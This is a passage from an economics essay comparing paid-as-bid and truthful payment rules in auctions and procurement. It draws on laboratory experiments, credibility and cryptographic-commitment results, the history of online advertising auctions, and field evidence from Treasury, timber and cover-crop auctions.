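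Having to remember six letters made people's offers in the truthful task look more random, but no closer to what somebody expecting to be paid their own offer would ask. If people were mistaking the truthful task for the pay-your-offer task, the extra load should have made that mistake more common. Students with lower scores on a reasoning test also did worse in the truthful task. Neither the load nor the test score made much difference in the pay-your-offer task.

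A much larger experiment gives the original explanation some support. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, ran the card task online with 2,575 people, after screening out inattentive participants. The cards were worth $1 or $3, and the hidden price could go up to $4, $5 or $6. Only 15.5% of offers exactly matched the card's value, and 31% came within a tenth of it. Offers were no better when people were certain to receive their earnings than when the money was hypothetical.

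The range of possible prices did affect offers. When the upper limit rose from $4 to $6, average offers rose by $0.42 for the $1 card and $0.46 for the $3 card. An honest offer would not have changed. Somebody who expected to receive their own offer should have asked for the midpoint between the card's value and the upper limit, which rose by $1. The increase would fit a little under half of the participants misreading the task in this way and the rest ignoring the limit. It could also mean that many people moved their offers towards the middle of whatever range they saw.

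In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the random price with human rivals. Four people each offered to sell a card, and whoever made the lowest offer sold at the second-lowest price offered. This time 43% of offers came within 10% of the card's value. Most offers still missed that range, but the higher share suggests that the card task exaggerates how badly people do in real auctions.

### How well people bid under paid-as-bid

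When people pay their own bid, nearly all of them can see that they should bid below their value. In Masuda and colleagues' pay-your-bid auction, 93% of bids made without advice were below value. More than 80% of students also answered every quiz question correctly, although the difference from the Vickrey auction wasn't statistically significant.

It is harder to judge how far to shade. Bids in that auction rose by about 80 yen for every extra 100 yen of value. Suppose that everybody simply bids 80% of value, and consider a student whose first item is worth 700 yen and whose second is worth 400. Their best reply is to bid 480 for the first and 320 for the second. The 80% habit is exactly right for the second item, but it leads them to bid 560 for the first. Their average profit falls from 107 yen to 93, or by about an eighth. (In a first-price sale of one item to three such bidders, the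 equilibrium bid is two-thirds of value.)

Losses of this size help explain a long dispute about first-price experiments. Drichoutis and colleagues recall Harrison's 1989 finding that participants' bids looked far from the theory, but the profit they could expect to lose as a result was tiny. Profit changes little around the best bid, so participants have little reason to look for it, and a bid far from equilibrium doesn't prove that somebody misunderstood the auction.

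Distraction and low test scores did no harm in the Athens experiment, which seems to favour paid-as-bid. But the students were bidding against a random number whose range they knew, so they didn't have to guess how far rivals would shade their bids.

Bichler, Goeree and colleagues, in *Spectrum Auction Design*, used a setting closer to a real market. Groups of four students bid for 24 radio licences in four frequency bands, where several licences in the same band were worth more together than separately. Some auctions were paid-as-bid, and others used core-selecting payments, which regulators in several countries have adopted. Core-selecting payments are related to the Clarke payment but are high enough that no group of losing bidders has offered more than the winners pay. The experiment compares paid-as-bid with a complicated rule that reduces shading but is not fully truthful.

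The researchers also varied whether students could bid on any of 2,400 packages of licences or only on 12. The sealed-bid auctions gave these results, with the last two columns as percentages of the highest total value that any allocation could achieve:

| Packages and payment rule | Honest bids | Value achieved | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 packages, paid-as-bid | 0% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
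| 12 packages, core-selecting | 32.3% | 97.2% | 77.3% |
| 2,400 packages, paid-as-bid | 0% | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| 2,400 packages, core-selecting | 18.1% | 91.8% | 65.5% |

Across all the formats, including rising-price ones, the payment rule had no statistically significant effect on the value achieved. Paid-as-bid raised the seller's revenue by about 18 percentage points. Bichler and colleagues count this as a benefit of simplicity, but it came at the bidders' expense. Although students who paid their own bids understood what they would pay, they bid only slightly below their values, perhaps because they didn't want to risk losing. With 12 packages, they kept about 3% of the possible value as profit, compared with 20% under core-selecting payments.

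In the table's row for paid-as-bid with 2,400 packages, the seller received more than the licences were worth to the winners, even though 99% of bids were below value. Either a few very large overbids won, or one of the figures is wrong.

### What a mistake costs

An error of a given size usually costs a bidder less in a truthful auction. In the earlier example with two producers and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a producer with a cost of 0.40 earns 0.18 on average from its best bid in either format. If it bids 0.10 too high in the second-price auction, it loses 0.005 on average, because the error matters only when the rival bids between 0.40 and 0.50. The same error in the first-price auction loses it 0.02, four times as much. In Drichoutis and Nayga's two tasks, a €1 error cost about 6 cents in the truthful version and 12.5 cents in the other.

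But an overbid in a sale can also raise the price another bidder pays. If all the students in Masuda and colleagues' Vickrey auction had bid honestly, each would have earned about 171 yen per auction on average. They earned 122 yen without advice and 137 with it. Some of the lost profit went to the seller, whose revenue was 1,126 yen without advice, compared with about 1,057 if everyone had bid honestly.

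The Vickrey auction also gave items to the wrong people slightly more often. It achieved 96.7% of the highest possible value without advice and 97.7% with it, compared with 98.8% and 99.0% for the paid-as-bid auction. (Giving each item to a random student would have achieved about 78%.) If everyone shades by a similar percentage, the highest bids still come from those with the highest values, but haphazard overbids can change the order. The experiment gave paid-as-bid an advantage because all the students drew their values from the same range. Bidders with values from different ranges would shade by different amounts, which could also change the order.

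No study seems to have asked people to bid for smoothly divided work under both payment rules, so nobody knows what mistakes producers would make under the alpha-proportional rule. It is possible to calculate what a given mistake would cost. In the running example, with alpha at 3 and a rival bid of 2, the cheaper producer's best bid is 1 under Myerson payments, for a profit of 1.45, and 2.27 under paid-as-bid, for a profit of 0.52. If they miss it, they lose:

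| Error in the bid | Loss under Myerson payments | Loss under paid-as-bid |
|---|---|---|
| 50% too low | 0.02 (1% of profit) | 0.40 (78%) |
| 25% too low | 0.01 (0.5%) | 0.08 (16%) |
| 25% too high | 0.01 (1%) | 0.04 (8%) |
| 50% too high | 0.05 (3%) | 0.11 (22%) |

Measuring bidding errors as percentages of the best bid makes the Myerson payment look slightly better, because its best bid is lower and the same percentage is therefore a smaller amount. If the producer bids 0.50 too high under each rule, they lose 0.05 under Myerson payments and 0.03 under paid-as-bid. As a share of profit, however, the loss is smaller under Myerson payments, at 3% compared with 6% under paid-as-bid, because the producer's profit is larger.

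Confusing the two rules is a bigger mistake, and it again costs the producer less under Myerson payments. A producer who wrongly expects to receive their own bid under Myerson payments, and so bids 2.27, still earns 1.14 of the possible 1.45. A producer who bids their cost of 1 under paid-as-bid, having heard that honesty is best in auctions, earns nothing. The buyer has more reason to worry about the first mistake, because it would move nearly half of the work from the cheaper producer to the more expensive one and raise the social cost from 1.11 to about 1.60, and the producer might never notice it.

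## Whether bidders can check what they are paid

Suppose a buyer bids $10 in a sealed second-price auction and the highest rival bid is $6. The buyer should win and pay $6, but the auctioneer invents a $9 bid and charges $9 instead. Neither bidder can detect this, because the buyer sees a price below their own bid, consistent with the rules, and the rival sees only that they lost. If the item is worth $10 to the buyer, the invented bid reduces their profit from $4 to $1.

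In a first-price sale, the auctioneer gains nothing by inventing a bid. The winner pays their own bid, so a fake bid below it doesn't change the price, and a fake bid above it loses the sale.

Some auctioneers do give in to this temptation. Akbarpour and Li quote one in Connecticut who ran second-price auctions by mail and admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

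### Checking a share of the work

Producers who share the work can check a paid-as-bid payment from their own bid and share. To check a Myerson payment, they normally need the other bids too, unless the buyer uses the alpha-proportional rule and publishes its table of multipliers. Under either payment rule, a producer who can't see the other bids can't check whether its share is right.

With alpha at 3, the honest bids of 1 and 2 in the running example lead to Myerson payments of 2.68 in total. If the buyer falsely tells the first producer that the rival bid 1.37, and the second that the rival bid 1.46, these bids imply shares of 72% and 28%, and both payments match the table. The buyer then pays 2.36, or 12% less. The producers would have to compare bids to discover this, because the false shares still add up to the whole job.

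Paid-as-bid doesn't prevent this either. At the equilibrium bids of 4.41 and 4.83, the buyer owes 4.59. The buyer could mislead both producers about each other's bids, give nearly all the work to the lower bidder, and pay about 4.41. Each payment would still equal the producer's bid times its share. A buyer who cares only about the bill has no reason to avoid doing this, unlike one who wants to keep two suppliers in business.

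### When cheating does not pay

In Akbarpour and Li's model, the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately. A departure from the rules is safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, meaning that some set of rival bids would have led to it under the rules. The explanation can differ between bidders. In the opening example, the winner's explanation is a rival bid of $9, and the loser's is that somebody bid more than $6. An auction is credible if no safe departure would raise the auctioneer's average revenue.

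They then prove a trilemma for the sale of one item. It covers auctions that earn the seller the highest possible average revenue and in which only the winner pays. Bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution, which must also meet a technical condition that the uniform and exponential distributions satisfy. Under these assumptions, no auction can be static (with one sealed bid from each bidder), truthful and credible all at once. Each pair of properties leads to a familiar format, with a suitable minimum price:

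| Format | Static | Truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rising-price | No | Yes | Yes |

A credible static auction has to be paid-as-bid. Suppose a winner who bids $10 sometimes owes $6 and sometimes $9, depending on the other bids. Whenever the price should be $6, the auctioneer can charge $9, because the winner cannot rule out rival bids that would justify it. Only a fixed price for each bid, which the winner pays whatever the others bid, removes this temptation. But then bidders will want to choose the lowest price that still wins, so truthful bidding is not a dominant strategy.

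A fixed price for each bid isn't enough to make an auction credible. Akbarpour and Li give the example of an auction that sells to the second-highest bidder at that bidder's own bid. The auctioneer would rather sell to the highest bidder. A first-price auction is credible because the highest bidder already wins under its rules. Under the alpha-proportional rule, higher bidders get some of the work, so the buyer in the running example could save money by breaking it.

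In a rising-price auction, the auctioneer can invent bids too, but without knowing how high the last bidder will go. Suppose values are spread evenly between $0 and $10, and the last real rival quits at $6. Selling at that point earns $6. If the auctioneer uses a fake rival to push the price to $7, there is a one-in-four chance that the bidder quits and the sale is lost, so average revenue falls to $5.25. But if the rival had quit at $3, pushing the price to $5 would raise average revenue from $3 to $3.57. The seller can remove this temptation by setting a minimum price of $5 from the start.

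The trilemma also extends to some divisible goods. In *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026) prove a version for shared computing capacity, where paid-as-bid is again credible but not truthful. In their simulations of such a market, an operator who cheated by inventing customers raised its revenue by about 0.9% to 2.2% of the total value the market created.

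### Where first-price auctions fall short

The result for first-price auctions assumes that everybody knows the right minimum price. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) drops this assumption by giving the seller a private cost. In its example, two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2 with equal probability. A seller with no cost should let both choose between bidding 1 and bidding 1.67. If the first bidder offers 1.67, the seller can pretend to have a high cost and tell the second bidder that the minimum is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller accepts the first bidder's offer, so average revenue rises from 1.67 to 1.83.

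Bidders who expect this trick will bid less, so being able to use it leaves the seller worse off. The seller can solve the problem by announcing the minimum price publicly. Setting a public deadline and accepting no bids before it also works, because the seller then can't use one bid to set another bidder's minimum.

*Very Credible Auction* (2026) also objects that a seller can demand more than the winning bid. A winner who bid $7 for something worth $10 to them would still rather pay $8 than lose it. But unlike the buyer who paid $9 in the opening example, this winner would know that the seller had broken the rules, and could complain or refuse to deal with the seller again.

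### Publishing the bids

The simplest way to let bidders check their payments in a truthful auction is to publish all the bids. Banchio and colleagues note that the United States and Canada do this after spectrum auctions, so bidders can recompute even complicated payments. This works as long as the auctioneer can't invent bidders, which is plausible when a few telecoms companies have to register but not when anyone can open an account online.

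Bidders may also want privacy. Akbarpour and Li point out that a mobile operator's rivals could take advantage of knowing how much it would pay for spectrum. They also note that Ireland, the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland have held spectrum auctions without disclosing the losing bids. Many procurement auctions forbid bidders to discuss their bids with each other. This rule is meant to prevent collusion, but it also stops bidders from catching a dishonest buyer.

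Nakamura and Okamoto (2026) show in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* that hiding losing bids from the seller as well makes it easier for the seller to cheat. Suppose three bidders have values of 100, 10 and 1, and the seller asks each of them privately about lower and lower thresholds. The seller can stop at 10 without learning how far below 10 the third value lies. But the seller has already learned the highest value, and can charge the winner 100 instead of 10, as if a rival had also valued the item at 100. They prove that, with at least three bidders and three possible values, every second-price procedure that protects low losing values in this way and relies on private questions lets the seller overcharge undetected.

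Vickrey suggested having a third party with no stake in the result run the auction. Akbarpour and Li reply that auction houses such as Christie's and Sotheby's earn a commission on the sale price, and that a neutral auctioneer would have little reason to work hard. Lovén and colleagues propose a similar separation for computing markets, in which the operator doesn't receive the customers' payments. In their model, the separation stops working if the operator owns even a small stake in the party that receives them.

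### Sealed commitments and deposits

Cryptography can stop the auctioneer from choosing fake bids after seeing the real ones. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) proposes a scheme in which each bidder first sends a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the bid without revealing it. The bidders reveal their bids only after the auctioneer has forwarded all the commitments to everyone. Anyone can then check that the bids match the commitments. The winner pays the second-highest revealed bid or the minimum price, whichever is higher.

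An auctioneer could still commit to fake bids of $7, $8, $9 and $11 in advance, wait to see the real bids, and reveal only the fakes that raise the price without winning. To deter this, Ferreira and Weinberg's rules fine anyone who doesn't reveal a committed bid, and the winner receives the fine.

The fine has to be large enough to make fake bids unprofitable. Ganesh and Zhang analyse a case with a single bidder whose value follows an exponential distribution. If the average value is $10, the best honest minimum price is also $10. The auctioneer could instead commit to a fake bid of $15 and hide it only when the real bid is between $10 and $15. The fake bid earns an extra $5 in 22% of auctions and leads to a fine in 14%. On average, the auctioneer gains $0.39 per auction if the fine is $5, but loses $0.33 if it is $10.

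The auctioneer can also cheat when messages are private. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2023) gives an example in which the auctioneer hides one bidder from another, gets the hidden bidder to reveal their bid, and only then sends the other bidder a commitment to a slightly higher fake bid. If all messages go through a public blockchain, the auctioneer can't do this, because everybody sees every commitment at the same time.

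Ganesh and Zhang extend the method to auctions with several winners. Bidders send commitments and deposits to a public ledger, reveal their bids, and lose the deposit if they don't. A program on the ledger then picks the winners and charges each of them their critical bid. They prove that this auction is truthful, credible and revenue-maximising under several conditions:

- The possible sets of winners must form a matroid. This means that any group of bidders who can win together can lose members and still be allowed, and that a smaller group can always add someone from a larger one. Selling a fixed number of identical items meets this condition, and so do separate quotas for different regions.
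- Values must be independent, and very high values must be rare enough. If they are at least as rare as under an exponential distribution, the deposit must be the highest minimum price that the seller would set for any one bidder alone. If high values are more common, the deposit has to be much larger, and for some distributions no deposit is enough.
- The messages must be public. With private messages and several items, the auctioneer can show different fake bids to different bidders, so the deposit has to be larger.

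The matroid condition matters because, under it, hiding one fake bid makes room for at most one more real winner, so the auctioneer pays at least one fine for each extra sale. Under other constraints, the auction can fail however large the deposit is. When high values are too common for any deposit to work, Ganesh and Zhang use a version in which the price rises in large steps and bidders add to their deposits as it rises.

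These results apply to bidders who either win or lose, so they do not cover the alpha-proportional rule, which gives every bidder a share. Cryptography also requires extra infrastructure, and Akbarpour and Li warn that bidders need persuading that it works. Bidders who struggle to follow a Myerson payment may find a cryptographic proof of it no easier to follow.

### Search advertising moved away from paid-as-bid

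Payment rules in online advertising have moved both away from paid-as-bid and toward it. The first change was mainly meant to make bidding easier. In 1997 the search company GoTo, later called Overture, began to auction the advertising slots beside search results. Advertisers could change their bids at any time and paid their own bid for each click.

*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) uses an example to explain why bids never settled. The top slot gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower slot gets 100. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The second advertiser bids $2.01 to get a slot, so the first bids $2.02 to get the top one. The second then bids $2.03, and so on. At about $3, the second advertiser does better by dropping back to $2.01 and taking the lower slot. The first then drops to $2.02, and the cycle starts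 again. Advertisers could easily check what they owed, but they had to keep watching each other's bids, and whoever reacted fastest had an advantage.

Google adopted a different rule, the generalized second-price auction, in 2002, and Overture later followed. Each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one place below. Lowering a bid without losing the slot no longer saves money, so advertisers have much less reason to keep adjusting their bids.

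The generalized second-price auction looks like Vickrey's but isn't truthful when there is more than one slot. Suppose the second slot gets 180 clicks instead of 100. If everyone bids honestly, the first advertiser pays $4 for each of 200 clicks and makes a profit of $1,200. If they bid $3 instead, they take the second slot, pay $2 a click and make $1,440. The auction charges $800 for the top slot, while the Myerson payment is $440, because the advertiser needs to beat the $2 bid for 180 of the clicks and the $4 bid for the other 20.

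Google nevertheless presented its auction as truthful. Li quotes its assurance that the auction used "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory" to keep advertisers from feeling they had paid too much. An advertiser who had seen every bid could have confirmed that Google charged the right amount under its rules, but bidding its true value would still have been a mistake.

A similar mistake can go unnoticed in software. Sarkar (2026), in *When Privacy Moves ML-Mediated Decisions On Device*, examined the code of an advertising auction that multiplies each bid by a factor for relevance and budget, then charges the winner just above the runner-up's multiplied bid. Suppose the factor is 0.4 for two advertisers. The first bids 1,000, which scores 400, and the second values winning at 800. An honest bid of 800 scores 320 and loses, but by bidding 1,100 the second advertiser scores 440, wins, and pays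 401. A truthful rule would have charged 1,000, so the second advertiser would not have wanted to win.

### Display advertising moved towards it

Exchanges that auction display advertising space, such as banners, mostly started with second-price rules, and distrust played a large part in their later move away from them. Akbarpour and Li quote trade-press reports from 2017 that some exchanges were raising their minimum prices after seeing the bids. If an exchange receives bids of $10 and $6 and then sets a minimum of $9, the winner pays $9 instead of $6, just as if the exchange had invented a $9 bid. Neither the advertiser nor the website selling the space had all the data needed to catch this.

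Several exchanges switched to first-price auctions in 2017 and 2018. Google did the same with its Ad Manager exchange in 2019 and with AdSense, its service for smaller websites, in 2021, but kept its search auctions as they were. Google said the change would reduce complexity and make the market more transparent. Ferreira and Weinberg also attribute the exchanges' switch to a desire for transparency.

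Competition between exchanges gave them another reason to switch to first-price auctions, which had little to do with trust or ease of bidding. Websites had begun to use header bidding, which asks several exchanges for offers at once and compares them. Suppose one exchange has bids of $10 and $4, and another has bids of $6 and $5. If both run second-price auctions and offer the resulting prices, the first offers $4 and the second offers $5, so the advertiser who bid $10 loses. An honest exchange could avoid this by passing on its highest bid and charging that amount. *First-Price Auctions in Online Display Advertising* (Despotakis, Ravi and Sayedi, 2021) gives this as the main explanation for the industry's switch.

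The switch made bidding harder, at least at first. Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021), in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, compared websites that changed format with others that had not. Prices rose immediately by 35% to 75% at the websites that switched, though after later switches the increase faded over time. This suggests that many advertisers at first kept bidding as if they would pay the second price, then learned to shade their bids. While they learned, they paid more, even though they could check the price more easily.

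Bidders who can check the price they pay still can't tell from it whether the auction treated all bidders alike. In April 2025 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for advertising exchanges and for the software that websites use to sell their space. The case examined Google's Last Look feature, which let its exchange see the best header-bidding offer before its own auction finished. If a rival exchange offered $5, Google's could win with a slightly higher price. Google ended Last Look when it moved to first-price auctions in 2019, but it introduced rules that stopped websites from setting a higher minimum price for its exchange than for others. The court found that Google had entrenched its monopoly by imposing anticompetitive policies on its customers.

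Chitra and colleagues had cited the government's lawsuit as a reason to want credible auctions. But the court's findings were about competition between exchanges, and paid-as-bid alone would not have prevented the conduct. Under paid-as-bid, an advertiser who wins through a favoured exchange can confirm that they paid what they bid, but the losing exchange cannot tell from the price whether someone saw its offer first.

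## Whether a simpler payment brings in more bidders

A producer who can't follow the payment rule may not bid. If Myerson payments deter enough producers, a buyer could do better with paid-as-bid, even though producers shade their bids under it. Field studies show that a payment rule can change who takes part, but in the best-documented case, weaker bidders entered because they had a better chance of winning, not because the rule was easier to understand.

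### When a bid is worth preparing

A bidder has to estimate costs, read the rules and decide what to ask. *Comparing Open and Sealed Bid Auctions* (Athey, Levin and Seira, 2008) uses a model of timber sales in which a firm takes part only if its expected profit exceeds the cost of entering. A confusing payment rule could add to that cost or make the firm underestimate its profit.

In the earlier auction for one job, two producers have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Against a rival who always takes part, a producer with cost *c* earns (1 − *c*)²/2 on average, whether the auction is first-price or second-price. If preparing a bid costs 0.10, bidding is worthwhile only for producers with costs below about 0.55. If working out an unfamiliar rule costs another 0.05, that limit falls to about 0.45.

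When producers share the work, the two payment rules also lead to different profits, and this difference can matter more to producers than the effort of understanding the rules. In the running example, with alpha at 3, the producer with a cost of 2 earns 0.12 under Myerson payments and 1.22 under paid-as-bid. If a bid costs 0.50 to prepare, this producer will take part only under paid-as-bid, even if they understand both rules. But if the buyer raises alpha to about 19 under paid-as-bid, to get the same split of the work as under Myerson payments, the producer's paid-as-bid profit falls to 0.01, and Myerson payments become more attractive. The number of bidders alone therefore can't show which rule they found easier to understand.

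An extra bidder is also worth more to the buyer under paid-as-bid. In the earlier example with equal costs of 1 and an alpha of 3, a third producer lowers the price per unit by 1 under paid-as-bid, but only by about 0.11 under Myerson payments.

Entry doesn't always match the model's predictions. *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had to pay to take part in second-price auctions. Bids were on average 15% to 35% above value when entry was cheap, and 17% to 29% above when it was expensive. Overbidding reduces the profit from taking part, yet in one of the three designs, more people entered than predicted when entry was expensive. Bidders who misunderstand a truthful auction may therefore still enter and bid badly.

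### Bids that can't lose money

Garimidi and colleagues suggest that fear of a loss might also keep producers away. They call a mechanism ex-post safe if every producer has a bid that never loses money, whatever the others do, and that makes a profit in at least some cases. The second condition excludes bids that avoid losses only because they can never earn anything. Without a safe bid, producers have to think carefully about their rivals to avoid a loss, and some may not enter.

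Paid-as-bid is ex-post safe. No bid at or above cost can lose money, and any bid above cost also meets the second condition.

The Tullock contest is not safe, because producers forfeit their offers whatever share they get, so any offer above zero can lose money if rivals offer enough. In the earlier example with a budget of 3, the producer with a cost of 2 offers 2/9, gets a third of the work and makes a profit of 0.11. If a third producer unexpectedly joined and offered 4/9, the same as the cheaper producer, the share of the producer with a cost of 2 would fall to a fifth and it would lose 0.02.

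An honest producer can't lose money under Myerson payments either, because its profit is the premium, an area that can't be negative. Under the alpha-proportional rule, that profit is always positive, even when bids are capped, as long as the producer's cost is below the cap.

Myerson payments protect producers from some mistakes that would lose them money under paid-as-bid. A producer who bids below cost under paid-as-bid loses money on any work they win. With alpha at 3, the Myerson premium covers the loss on any bid of at least two-thirds of cost. For example, suppose a producer with a cost of 2 underestimates it and bids 1.50 against a rival bid of 1. They lose 0.11 under paid-as-bid but make 0.09 under Myerson payments.

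Paid-as-bid's advantage is therefore that producers can see it is safe, because they know each unit will earn them exactly what they asked for. Under Myerson payments, they might worry that a formula they can't follow will leave them with less than their costs. But the buyer could address this worry without explaining the formula, by promising to pay producers at least their bid for each unit. Producers could check that promise afterwards from their own bid and share.

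In *Options for Improving Conservation Programs*, Hellerstein, Higgins and Roberts (2015) advise the US Department of Agriculture that an auction should be "safe for sellers to participate in" and that sellers should know how to improve their offers. But ex-post safety covers only the cost of the work, so a producer who spends 0.20 on preparing a bid and then earns 0.12 still ends up worse off.

### What a small bidder has to predict

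A producer can avoid losses under paid-as-bid without knowing anything about the market, but needs to predict the market to make a good profit. Small producers in a large uniform-price auction don't need to make that prediction, so paid-as-bid may deter the bidders a simple payment is supposed to attract.

Suppose a producer has a cost of 0.25 per unit, and the cutoff between winning and losing bids is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60. Under a uniform price, the producer bids 0.25, always wins and earns 0.25 per unit on average. Under paid-as-bid, a producer who can predict the cutoff exactly bids just below it and earns about the same. A producer who can't predict it does best by bidding 0.425, which wins seven times out of eight and earns 0.15 per unit on average.

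An exact forecast is therefore worth about 0.10 per unit under paid-as-bid and nothing under a uniform price. If it costs 5 to make, it pays off for a firm with 100 units to sell but not for a firm with 10. Without it, the small firm earns about 40% less per unit than the large firm, not counting what the large firm spends on the forecast. *How competitive are pay-as-bid auction games?* (2025) raises the same concern about electricity markets, where paid-as-bid can favour firms that are better at predicting the market.

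Heller and Lengwiler's *Should the Treasury Price-Discriminate?* traces this debate in government borrowing to 1959, when the economist Milton Friedman proposed that the US Treasury sell its debt at a uniform price. At the time, the Treasury auctioned its short-term bills on a paid-as-bid basis. *Uniform-Price Auctions*, an evaluation for the Treasury by Malvey, Archibald and Flynn, explains that some economists expect a uniform price to attract more bidders because it makes specialised knowledge of demand less important, and so saves bidders the cost of collecting it. Chari and Weber's *How the U.S. Treasury Should Auction Its Debt* (1992) argued that a uniform price would also raise more revenue.

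By then, small investors could already avoid forecasting. Since 1947, the Treasury has accepted noncompetitive bids, which state an amount but no price, for its bills. It fills these bids in full, at a price the competitive bids determine. According to Malvey and colleagues, a typical auction in the mid-1990s attracted 75 to 85 competitive bidders and almost 20,000 noncompetitive bids. The easiest option was by far the most popular, although each noncompetitive bidder could buy at most $1 million of bills or $5 million of longer-term debt. Friedman's argument still mattered for investors who wanted to buy more.

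### The Treasury tries a uniform price

In September 1992, the Treasury announced that it would sell all its two-year and five-year notes at a uniform price. Hellerstein and colleagues report that the Treasury made this change partly because research suggested that more bidders would take part. It kept paid-as-bid for three-year and ten-year notes, which made it possible to compare the two formats.

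Under the uniform price, the largest dealers bought less of the debt for themselves. Malvey and colleagues found that the share of two-year notes going to the top five and top ten dealers fell by about 5% to 15%. The dealers' large customers increased their share of both two-year and five-year notes from about 17% to 25%. Neither change occurred for the notes the Treasury still sold paid-as-bid. But the main dealers as a group bought about as much as before, and the difference in revenue was not statistically significant.

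These figures show who bought the notes, not how many people bid, and they don't isolate the effect of ease of understanding. Malvey and colleagues point out that under a uniform price, a buyer who wants to be sure of getting notes can bid well above the market, because they will probably pay less than they bid. Under paid-as-bid, they would pay their full bid. The uniform price would therefore appeal to such a buyer even if they understood both rules equally well.

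The Treasury also changed other auction rules around the same time. Heller and Lengwiler argue that one can't attribute a difference in results from experiments of this kind to the auction format alone. Treasury buyers also have forecasting help that many producers lack, because investors begin trading the notes before the auction and even an outsider can get a good idea of the likely price. The Treasury nevertheless adopted the uniform price for all its securities in 1998.

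### Loggers, mills and sealed bids

Sales of timber from US national forests offer a cleaner comparison because the government chose some auction formats at random. Athey and colleagues studied sales between 1982 and 1990 in California and in two forests on the Idaho-Montana border. The Forest Service sold some tracts by rising-price auction and others by sealed first-price auction. In one district, officials apparently chose the format by drawing coloured marbles from a bag. Elsewhere the choice depended partly on the size of the sale, so the researchers compared tracts similar in size and other features.

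The bidders were mills, which could process the timber themselves, and loggers, which could not. Mills were usually willing to pay more. Sealed auctions attracted about 10% more loggers, or two to three extra for every ten sales, and about the same number of mills. Loggers also won slightly more often in sealed auctions. Winning bids in Idaho and Montana were about 10% higher in sealed auctions, or roughly $13,000 per sale, but California showed no significant difference.

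The paid-as-bid format did bring in more small bidders, but ease of understanding probably wasn't the reason. A rising-price auction is easier to bid in, so it should have attracted more loggers if ease had been the deciding factor.

Athey and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the mills shade their bids. Strong bidders shade more in a first-price auction, so a weaker bidder sometimes wins.

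In Vickrey's example, a weaker buyer has a value of up to 1 and a stronger buyer has a value of up to 2. Before learning their value, the weaker buyer can expect to earn 0.083 in a rising-price auction and 0.097 in a first-price auction. If taking part costs 0.09, they will enter only the first-price auction. The stronger buyer can expect to earn 0.58 in the rising-price auction and 0.51 in the first-price auction, so they will enter either one.

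The researchers tested this explanation by estimating the firms' values and entry costs from the sealed auctions alone. They then used these estimates to predict how many loggers would enter the rising-price auctions:

| Region | Predicted loggers per sale | Actual loggers per sale |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho and Montana | 2.67 | 2.75 |
| California | 1.90 | 1.95 |

The model assumes that bidders understand both formats perfectly and that entering costs the same in each. Its predictions are so close that they leave little for differences in understanding to explain. The researchers estimated a typical entry cost of about $2,900 in Idaho and Montana and $5,100 in California. Surveying a tract can cost several thousand dollars by itself, so learning the auction rules was probably a small part of the expense.

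In the model, when the mills compete honestly, sealed bidding raises revenue mostly because the extra loggers bid. With the same bidders in both formats, sealed bidding raises revenue by less than 1%, and the wrong bidder wins so rarely that the loss of value is under $100 per sale. With the extra loggers, it raises revenue by 2% to 5%. That is less than the 10% difference in Idaho and Montana, where Athey and colleagues suspect that the mills sometimes cooperated in rising-price auctions to keep prices down.

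### Paying farmers to plant cover crops

A British scheme provides a more direct comparison between paid-as-bid and a uniform price. Farmland around Poole Harbour, on England's south coast, releases nitrogen into the water, so a local water company pays farmers to plant crops over the winter that absorb some of it. Farmers bid online, and the auction accepts the bids that offer the cheapest reduction in nitrogen. Balmford, Collins and colleagues persuaded the organisers to switch from paid-as-bid to a uniform price in 2019. Their paper, *Pricing rules for PES auctions* (2023), compares the scheme with a control, a similar scheme elsewhere in England that kept paid-as-bid.

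Bids around Poole Harbour fell by 29% to 45% relative to the control, depending on the statistical model. Lower bids don't necessarily save money under a uniform price, because every winner receives the highest winning bid. To measure the effect on cost, the researchers combined the farmers' actual bids into 1,000 simulated auctions under each rule, all with the same target for reducing nitrogen. The typical payment fell about 37%, from £1.41 to £0.89 per kilogram.

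The effect on participation was much less clear. The typical simulated auction had 14 farmers under paid-as-bid and 16 under the uniform price, and the difference was not statistically significant. Part of it may also have come from a change in who could bid, since the number of eligible farmers rose from 280 to 318 in 2020 and six of the newly eligible farmers took part. The two uniform-price auctions before that drew 12 and 16 farmers, an average of 14, which was about the same as the average for the four paid-as-bid auctions in 2017 and 2018. Under either rule, around 95% of eligible farmers didn't bid.

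Still, the same number of farmers took part even though the payment per kilogram had fallen by more than a third. This could mean that bidding had become less of a burden. Changes to existing bids fell from 57% of the farmers' actions on the website under paid-as-bid to 22% under the uniform price, and the share of actions in the last 24 hours fell from 49% to 35%. Farmers also told the organisers that they preferred the uniform price, but Balmford and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal and suggest that farmers may simply have found equal payments fairer.

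But farmers also had a better chance of winning after the switch, which would have made up for some of the lower payment. The organisers had replaced their fixed nitrogen target with a fixed budget, so they could buy more as bids fell. They accepted between 81% and 98% of bids, up from between 40% and 69% in 2017 and 2018. With fewer rejections, farmers had less reason to revise their bids. Revising had also become more awkward, because farmers now had to delete a bid on the website and submit it again.

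The organisers also lowered the maximum bid and changed the feedback farmers saw, so the study measures the combined effect of these changes and the new payment rule. Balmford and colleagues argue that the payment rule was the main cause of the lower bids, which is plausible given how large and sudden the fall was. The study doesn't isolate ease of understanding, because a uniform price also changes which bid is most profitable, so even a farmer who understood both rules perfectly would have lowered their bids.

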